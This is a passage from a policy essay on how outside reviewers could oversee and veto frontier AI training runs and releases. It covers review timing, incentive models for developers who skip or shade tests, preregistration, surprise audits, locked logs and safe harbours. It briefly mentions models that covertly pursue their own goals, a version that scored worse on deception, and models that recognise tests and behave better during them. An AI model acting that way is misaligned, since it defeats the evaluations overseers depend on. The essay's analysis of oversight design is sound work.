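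Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review a record of what staff changed after each warning. It says it is very uncertain how much easier detection would be during training. It also hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the answer. But the record of changes would be useful even if the rest proved difficult, because nobody can reconstruct it from the finished model.

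### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

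*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case, it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

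Company executives hold these vetoes. They may also care about the launch schedule, although OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect safety. An external reviewer would gain most from the dissent report, which records the best objections before the company has spent most of the money. At release, the reviewer could check which of those objections proved right.

The September guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment after training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI still judges its own evidence at each step, though its internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine the decision. The outside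 assessors who began work in November cover training and internal use but cannot stop either.

Anthropic has also written about risks that arise before release. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic's alignment risk update on Mythos, the model Anthropic held back, describes some monitoring of training. Outsiders can learn something from this about a model they cannot test, but the report was written after training, so it gave them no say in whether the run went ahead.

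### Four points at which a reviewer could decide

No single date gives a reviewer both good evidence and a cheap refusal.

| Review point | What the reviewer can know | What a refusal costs | What the developer can still do earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The plan, the security, and results from earlier models, but nothing about the new one | Delay and idle computers, with most of the training cost still unspent | Buy chips, run smaller experiments, design the run |
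| Before wide internal use | Tests on a trained model, and how the company will monitor it | Training is paid for, and the company's engineers lose a useful tool | Train the model, and let a small team use it |
| Before release | Full tests, known jailbreaks, and the record of internal use | The planned launch and its revenue | Use the model internally, rate it, and promise it to customers |
| After a major update | How people use the model, and how it differs from the old version | Often little, since customers can keep the old version | Decide whether the update counts as major |

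A review before internal use looks especially useful because the reviewer can test a real model and the company has not yet reorganised its work around the model. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Stix and colleagues suggest that the company prepare a system card at this stage and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They also point out that regulators in other fields, such as dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, already restrict what organisations may do internally.

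But this review comes after training, so it does nothing about theft or misbehavior during training. A developer could also keep calling its internal use a small trial even as the number of users grew. The rule would need to define wide use by specific criteria, such as how many staff have access or whether agents can change the company's code.

A review tied to a model's ability would be harder to postpone. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, even if that happens during training. It also suggests testing after significant changes, such as a new tool or a longer context window, and after outsiders find new ways to bring out a model's abilities. Such discoveries can make a model more dangerous after approval, even if the developer hasn't changed it.

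InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. They favour limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, so approaching a limit could trigger a review before the model is finished.

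OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

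### The case against reviewing early

A reviewer who intervenes early may have almost nothing to judge, and one who decides before training has to guess from earlier models. Researchers struggle to predict how even a finished model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Apollo Research says it is unclear how to test for a model that covertly pursues its own goals, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one emerge in the wild.

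The legal standard can make this worse, as the imminent-risk test in Anthropic's leaked draft bill would. Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the government would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that each order would expire after 45 days, when the government would have to prove its case again. Wiblin is a critic of the bill, but his objection follows from the terms he describes, because hardly anyone could show before a training run begins that the resulting model would pose an imminent danger.

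A reviewer could more easily judge whether the company had isolated its test environments, switched on its monitors and protected the model against theft, because these are facts about the present. A developer that failed could usually fix the fault and start again. The reviewer would learn little about how dangerous the model would become, so the review could not replace later tests.

Early review may also slow harmless work. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and many of its Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new systems, which suggests that the delays had affected that work too. Suppose a company starts 200 training runs a year, only four of which produce a much more capable model. A ten-day review of every run would cause 2,000 days of delay in total. Reviewing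 only those four would reduce the total to 40 days, but would require knowing in advance which four they are.

Apollo Research argues that its assessments would not delay launches, because evaluators could work while training continued. Tests on a final version do delay the release, since they can't begin until the model is nearly finished. This is a good argument if the evaluators only advise, but a reviewer with a veto has to be able to stop the run. The developer must then either pause training during the review, which delays the launch, or keep spending money on a run that the reviewer may stop.

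Competition makes any delay more damaging to a developer. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Both companies were able to wait for a while, but a smaller developer might not survive the same delay.

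### Signs that the decision came first

Internal use tends to spread gradually, so there may be no day when anyone decided to deploy the model. A reviewer can ask how many employees and automated agents had access each week and what they were allowed to do. If 20 testers had the model in March and 2,000 engineers relied on it by May, a review in June came late, even if the company still called the model experimental. Access logs are better evidence than people's memories, particularly if nobody can alter the logs afterwards. OpenAI recommends this protection for its agents' records.

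A reviewer can learn little from a new name or version number about how much a model has changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that companies increasingly update models without retraining them completely, so a series of small updates can produce what is effectively a new model without anyone reviewing it as one. GPT-6.1 Astra's name suggested a minor revision, but the model did worse than its predecessor on deception. The reviewer can ask which base model a version came from, how much further training it received and how it compares with the last version that passed a full review. The same questions apply when a model that failed returns under another name. If the developer has corrected the fault, it should be able to show which change did so.

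The launch date is easier to check. The reviewer can compare the date the company first promised customers the model with the date the last important test result arrived. Companies have to plan ahead, and a provisional launch date is harmless if staff can move it. It becomes worrying when the company shortens tests to meet it, for instance when an evaluation planned for three weeks takes four days after a manager confirms the date. Automation may explain some of the time saved, as an OpenAI safety leader said in 2025 after reports that the company had shortened its reviews. The reviewer could then ask for an example of an earlier launch that the company moved because of a test result, and what it told customers at the time.

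## Choosing rules that make hiding less worthwhile

A reviewer who notices a shortened test can ask about it, but the rules of a veto influence whether the developer finds it worthwhile to shorten the test in the first place. In the earlier numerical example, the developer stopped testing because it would lose 60 from a bad result under the veto but only 50 from releasing a dangerous model. A government could reduce the loss from a bad result, increase the loss from releasing a dangerous model, or refuse untested models altogether.

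### Making the full test worth running

A bad result costs the developer 60, of which 30 is for fixing the danger and 30 comes from delay and the effort of convincing the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer promises a quick decision and lets the developer sell the model to a few vetted customers in the meantime, which cuts the second 30 to 5. A bad result then costs 35, and the full test leaves the developer with 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 35 = 91 on average. Skipping the test leaves it with 90, and the half test, which catches half of the dangers, leaves it with 89.5. The developer now runs the full test even though the rules would still let it launch without one.

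The government could instead leave the cost at 60 and fine any developer whose untested model proves dangerous. If d is the chance that the authorities detect the danger and P is the fine, not testing is worth 90 − 0.2 × dP to the developer. The full test is worth 86, so it is the better choice when dP exceeds 20. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the fine must be above 80.

If only untested models are fined, the developer can avoid the fine by running the half test. The table shows the payoff from each choice when L is 50, the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 25 per cent.

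| Rule | No test | Half test | Full test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original veto, bad result costs 60 | 90 | 87 | 86 | No test |
| Bad result costs 35 | 90 | 89.5 | 91 | Full test |
| Fine for untested models only | 85 | 87 | 86 | Half test |
| Fine also covers dangers that a half test missed | 85 | 84.5 | 86 | Full test |

To extend the fine to weak tests, the reviewer has to say in advance which tests are good enough. Otherwise it would also fine developers that tested honestly but were unlucky.

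Under the cheaper process, a reviewer who hurries may clear a model that still has the fault. If that happened to one dangerous model in 20, 1 per cent of releases would be dangerous and the developer's payoff from the full test would be 90.5. If it happened to one in ten, the developer would gain nothing by testing. The cheaper process also fails to persuade a developer that bears only 20 of the harm, because a bad result would have to cost that developer less than 10 and the fix alone costs 30.

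A fine can deter that developer, but dP must exceed 50, so at the same chance of detection the penalty must be above 200, or twice the value of the launch. The developer may not have the money, particularly after a disaster. A bond paid in advance might help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests returning such a bond in stages to developers who take part in good faith in a voluntary scheme for reporting safety information. A reviewer with a veto could hold a bond against future fines. A large bond would tie up capital, which is harder for a small developer than for a rich one.

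### Refusing models that lack the required tests

If the reviewer refuses untested models by default, a developer gains nothing by not testing, so even one that bears little of the harm has to test. Evidence from drug regulation gives this rule some support, although the evidence that companies submit unfavourable trials is better than the evidence that they run more trials. The rule's weakness is that the developer looks for the least demanding test the reviewer will accept.

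A required list could narrow that choice by stating, for each danger, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of specialist effort. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) foresee two problems with such standards: companies work towards the listed measure and lose sight of the danger behind it, and standards bodies take years to revise a text while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and let auditors choose their own methods and definitions of success.

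For a veto, this suggests that the law should list the dangers, while the reviewer should list the tests and revise them after each major AI model. Developers would lose some predictability, which seems valuable because in Henry and Ottaviani's model a firm researches for longer when it knows the standard. The reviewer could reduce that loss by publishing the standard of proof while keeping the test questions secret.

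Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. This puts Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" into practice, but it helps only with things the auditor knows to ask for.

Refusal by default also stops or delays harmless launches. In the example, a developer that had to run the full test would drop any launch worth less than 14. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a broader one lasting several months $1 million or more. A leading developer could easily afford this, but the expense could keep a start-up from launching. The reviewer could exempt models that are clearly less capable than ones it has already approved, but it might then miss a model that is dangerous in one narrow field.

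### Filing the plan before the results exist

A registration rule would require the developer to tell the reviewer, before testing, which set-ups it will use, how many attempts it will allow and what will count as a pass. The developer could no longer run five tests and present the most reassuring one as its only test, because the reviewer would have the plans for the other four.

The best-known evidence comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

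In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure that they had not named as the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far from the earlier trials' rate of 57 per cent.

But Kaplan and Irvin say that their data cannot show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute was more closely involved in running the later trials. Many of the later trials were also registered late, since 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened to the public.

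Studies in other fields are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, even after adjusting for trial size and industry sponsorship. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that the share of positive results was no lower in studies with registered plans. However, those studies had larger samples, and more of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. Both practices would improve capability evaluations, because small tests can miss dangers.

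A stricter version, the registered report, has done better. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone has results, so the researchers gain nothing from a positive finding. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings. It also describes a comparison in which 353 researchers judged 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria and did not rate the ordinary papers higher on any of them.

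A filed plan may matter only when somebody enforces it, which would reconcile these results. The FDA compares the plan with the full data, and a journal that accepts a registered report has already approved the methods. A public registry may store a plan that no one reads again. An AI reviewer would therefore need the plan, all the results, and an explanation for every plan that has no result.

Registration would do harm if it discouraged testers from following up surprises. A specialist who finds an odd weakness should be able to probe it immediately, without waiting for permission. The developer could run as many unregistered tests as it liked, provided that it reported any danger it found and did not use the tests as evidence of safety.

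### Inspections that the developer cannot prepare for

By rerunning a sample of the developer's tests, a reviewer can check the whole set without reading every record, but only if the developer doesn't know which tests the reviewer will choose. Suppose the developer has altered 10 of its 200 test records to make them look better. A reviewer who picks 20 at random has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10. If the developer learns beforehand which 20 the reviewer will pick, it can make sure those records are accurate, and the chance falls to zero.

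The accounting firm KPMG provides a real example. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reports in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) that KPMG then hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential files with him, including the list of audits the board planned to inspect in 2015.

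That first list was of limited use, because KPMG had already locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. In March 2016, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion read the names of 13 clients over the phone. This time the papers were still open, because auditing rules allowed auditors 45 days after an audit report to organize the file. KPMG staff went back through the papers of seven banks and suggested revisions.

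That year's inspections produced no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general reserves for bad loans, an area in which the board had often found fault. The board chose two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed to study as successes. After the scheme came to light, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in how six of them handled loan reserves. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

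The leak came from the reviewer's side. Sweet and a second PCAOB employee, who passed on information before joining KPMG, had both wanted jobs at the firm. Reviewers of AI face the same temptation, because the companies pay well and few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, though they accept that a long one might exclude too many available experts.

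Under the proposal, the reviewer would run its own tests in a secure environment where the developer could neither watch nor interfere. The developer would also promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. To check this, the reviewer could hide distinctive strings of text among the questions and later test whether the model had learned them. These measures would not stop a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it, because the model can do that without advance notice.

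Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. They think auditors at the second level could expose selective reporting by repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations. Only the fourth level includes regular unannounced inspections. It is meant to defeat elaborate deception, including hidden training runs, and they consider it infeasible today. A reviewer could start surprise checks on test records much sooner, because those checks require only access to the records and enough computing power to repeat some of the tests.

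### Records that nobody can tidy up later

KPMG now locks its electronic papers within two business days of an audit report. An AI developer could do something similar when a test ends, without the reviewer having to hold the files. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and the hash changes if anyone alters even one character. The developer would send the reviewer the hash on the day it finished the file. The reviewer could later ask for the file, recalculate the hash and check whether the two matched.

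The developer could still write several versions and send a fingerprint of each, so it would have to produce every file that matched a fingerprint on the list. Fingerprints also can't recover a doubt that nobody wrote down, so the reviewer needs a rule that whenever staff accept a borderline result, they write a short dated note with the conclusion, the main objection and the name of the person who decided. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read release checklists and records of concerns that staff raised with senior managers, then interview staff about how the company really makes decisions.

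There is little evidence for such duties. Google's deleted chats show what can be lost without a duty, and the two KPMG lists show that locking files limits later changes, but neither case measures how candid the notes were. A company can satisfy a note-taking rule with bland notes. Honest notes carry a legal risk, so a developer is more likely to write them if the law limits how others may use them.

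### Leniency for prompt reports

A safe harbour addresses that risk by promising a reduced penalty, or none, to a company that quickly reports its own problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had one since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation independently of any government inspection, reports it promptly and corrects it. EPA (2020) calls this a robust programme for encouraging disclosure and timely correction.

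Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, questioned that claim after comparing the violations that companies reported with those the EPA found by its usual methods. The typical self-reported violation was fairly minor. It was more likely than the violations the EPA found to be a failure to file a report, and less likely to involve pollution. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have kept quiet about them because admitting one would still mean paying to correct it and attracting attention.

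Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) is more positive. It found that firms that reported violations and committed to self-policing then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators responded by shifting enforcement resources away from them. Their earlier working paper found that accidental toxic releases also declined on average, but it found strong evidence of a decline only at facilities with clean records. A reviewer would therefore be too trusting if it relaxed its checks on every developer that reported a problem.

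An AI safe harbour modelled on the EPA's would probably encourage developers to report missing logs and misconfigured tests. Such reports are useful, as the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations showed. Developers would be less likely to report a test result that stops a launch, because they would give up far more than the fine they avoided. To encourage them to report it, the reviewer has to reduce the launch delay as well as the fine.

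Kolt and colleagues recognised in 2024 that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They proposed liability safe harbours for developers, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours mainly for auditors and outside researchers, whom a company might otherwise sue or lock out of its systems. They are wary of protecting developers and warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

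The numerical example supports their caution. Suppose the developer loses 35 from a bad result, and the safe harbour also reduces its loss from releasing a dangerous model from 50 to 45. Not testing then yields 100 − 0.2 × 45 = 91, the same as the full test, so the developer no longer has an incentive to test. Leniency should therefore cover finding and reporting a danger before release, but the developer should stay fully liable for the harm if it releases the model anyway.

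### Separating the people who gather facts from those who can block

Aviation takes the separation further. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares what it learns. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

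It is hard to say how much safer this has made flying, because voluntary reports don't measure how often mistakes happen and airlines adopted many other safeguards over the same decades. A pilot's report is also difficult to trace partly because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so their reports would be easier to trace. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports before other companies and outside experts see them, but they concede that readers might identify the developer from the tests described.

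A veto could still use this structure. One team would talk to staff, read internal documents and order extra tests. A second team would decide on the launch, and it would see the test results but not the remarks that prompted the tests. An engineer with a tentative doubt could then speak to the first team without feeling that she had stopped the product. Adams and Ferreira's model supports a similar split.

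The fact-finders must not work for the company. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the FAA relied on Boeing employees to represent the agency's interests in certifying the design. According to Brundage and colleagues, 39 per cent of these employees said in internal surveys that they felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

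Separation can also leave important facts with people who cannot act on them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did too little with what they knew, even though they worked within a single organisation. The first team would need a duty to tell the second about any sign of imminent danger, and to identify the source if the second team could not judge the danger without it. Staff should know about that exception before they speak.

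### Conditions between yes and no

When a reviewer can only approve or refuse a model, the developer has a lot to lose from a borderline result. A reviewer with more options could remove the model's access to certain tools, require closer monitoring or limit the model to vetted customers, as the US government did for a time with Mythos 5. Limited approval is one way to reduce the developer's loss after a bad result from 60 to 35. It also helps a reviewer act on moderate evidence, since a mistake would do less damage.

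No study has compared graduated conditions with a simple veto over AI. Experience with banks suggests that graduated conditions would weaken the temptation to shift any one result, but extend it to more results. If a developer loses 60 units of value when it is refused, it has a strong motive to move a result across the single threshold. If it loses 15 at each of four steps, it gains less from any one shift, but a result is more likely to be close to a threshold. German banks understated risk under a sliding scale, where every small reduction in reported risk lowered the capital they had to hold.

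Regulators also have to enforce conditions after launch, and the uncollected US fines over unposted drug trials show how easily enforcement can lapse. An AI developer that may sell a model while working on a fix has less reason to finish the fix. Permission to sell should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer shows that it has met the condition. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model, its safeguards or the way people use it changes materially.

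### Penalties for false statements and protection for staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The usual limit on fines applies, which for a large company is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

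If the 100 units in the example stand for a launch worth $1 billion, it takes an expected penalty of $200 million to make the developer test. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is far below that. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million, which would be enough if the chance of detection were above one in three. Skipping a test can also be a breach in itself, because the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But where the law leaves the choice of tests to the developer, a penalty for misstatements helps only if the developer has to say something false to hide a gap.

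A developer that accurately reports only the best of five tests has not lied, and it may believe its interpretation. But the reviewer can require a named executive to sign a statement that the file lists every evaluation staff started. Leaving out the other four tests would then make that statement false. The signed statement would also establish whether the developer ran forty tests or forty-three, which Milgrom's regulator needed to know.

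Penalties alone did not stop misconduct at KPMG. In 2017 the SEC ordered the firm's auditors to take training after an earlier case, and staff then shared answers to the training exams. Some auditors had previously changed the pass mark in an exam's web address to pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. KPMG paid $50 million over the stolen lists and the cheating, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of auditing $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved with the stolen lists, then its largest penalty for an individual in a settled case.

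The inspection scheme ended because a KPMG partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about a coming inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. The exam cheating was far more widespread, yet nobody reported it to the firm's ethics hotline before the investigation began. Staff may have kept quiet because so many colleagues, including senior partners, were taking part. A developer's staff may likewise report a stolen test paper more readily than a habit of generous scoring that the whole team shares.

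SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to breaches of the Act. SB 53 may not cover people who come across a problem by accident, such as an engineer who maintains the computers used for a test. Other employment law might protect her, but she would have to find that out first. Brundage and colleagues propose that the highest level of audit include rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing or theft. Rewards attract more reports, including some mistaken ones, and might lead an employee to approach the authorities before giving her manager a chance to fix the problem.

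### Keeping developers from shopping for a lenient reviewer

Every safeguard so far depends on the reviewer wanting to find problems. AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically choose and pay the private verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. Suppose each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of approving a borderline model, independently of the others. A developer that may try three reviewers would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one approval, compared with 40 per cent if it were assigned a single reviewer.

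The government could assign reviewers at random. Alternatively, it could require a developer to disclose every reviewer it has approached and to treat a refusal as binding until an appeal succeeds. Brundage and colleagues favour standard contracts and fees that do not depend on an auditor's findings, though they note that an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They list insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as other sources of payment, but say evidence on these is limited and do not choose among them.

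AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. But the insurer would bear losses only up to the policy limit, so its incentive to guard against a disaster far beyond that limit would be too weak, for the same reason the developer's is.

### Which safeguards address which response

In the table below, "strong" means comparisons in another industry are hard to explain any other way. "Weak" covers single cases, conflicting studies and indirect evidence. "Absent" means the case rests only on reasoning or a model, and a dash means the safeguard is not aimed at that response. No entry is based on evidence from a developer that has worked under a standing veto.

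| Safeguard | Testing less | Recording less | Favourable reporting | Deciding before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default, with required tests | Weak | – | – | Absent, and only if it covers training or internal use |
| Test plans filed in advance | – | – | Strong if the reviewer gets all the data, weak otherwise | – |
| Surprise sampling and reviewer-run tests | Weak | – | Weak | – |
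| Locked logs and dated decisions | – | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Safe harbour for prompt reports | Absent | Absent | Weak, mostly for minor problems | – |
| Separate fact-finders | – | Weak | Weak | – |
| Graduated conditions | Absent | – | Weak, and not all of it encouraging | Absent |
| Penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers | Absent | Weak | Weak | – |

The last column has the fewest entries because most of these safeguards improve the file the reviewer receives but don't affect when it arrives. Dated logs could at least prove that the company began relying on a model before the review, and a review before wide internal use would give the reviewer a chance to act on those logs.

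The most direct conflict is between leniency and deterrence. Developers have less reason to prevent problems if they expect forgiveness, and less reason to look for them if they expect severe punishment. Release is a workable dividing line. Before release, the reviewer treats a reported danger as something to fix and punishes a developer that concealed one. After release, the developer is liable for any harm its system causes, even if it reports the harm promptly, although a prompt report might reduce the punitive part of a fine.

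Record-keeping similarly conflicts with candour, because even a strict logging rule cannot make staff write down doubts that might later be used against them. The law could let the reviewer use such notes freely and restrict their use in lawsuits, but people the model harmed would then lose some of their best evidence.

Surprise checks also conflict with a promise of predictable treatment. Developers plan better when they know what the reviewer wants, but knowing what it will inspect also makes cheating easier. The reviewer can publish the required safety level and its decision deadline while keeping the sample secret. It can't be as specific about the tests, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them.
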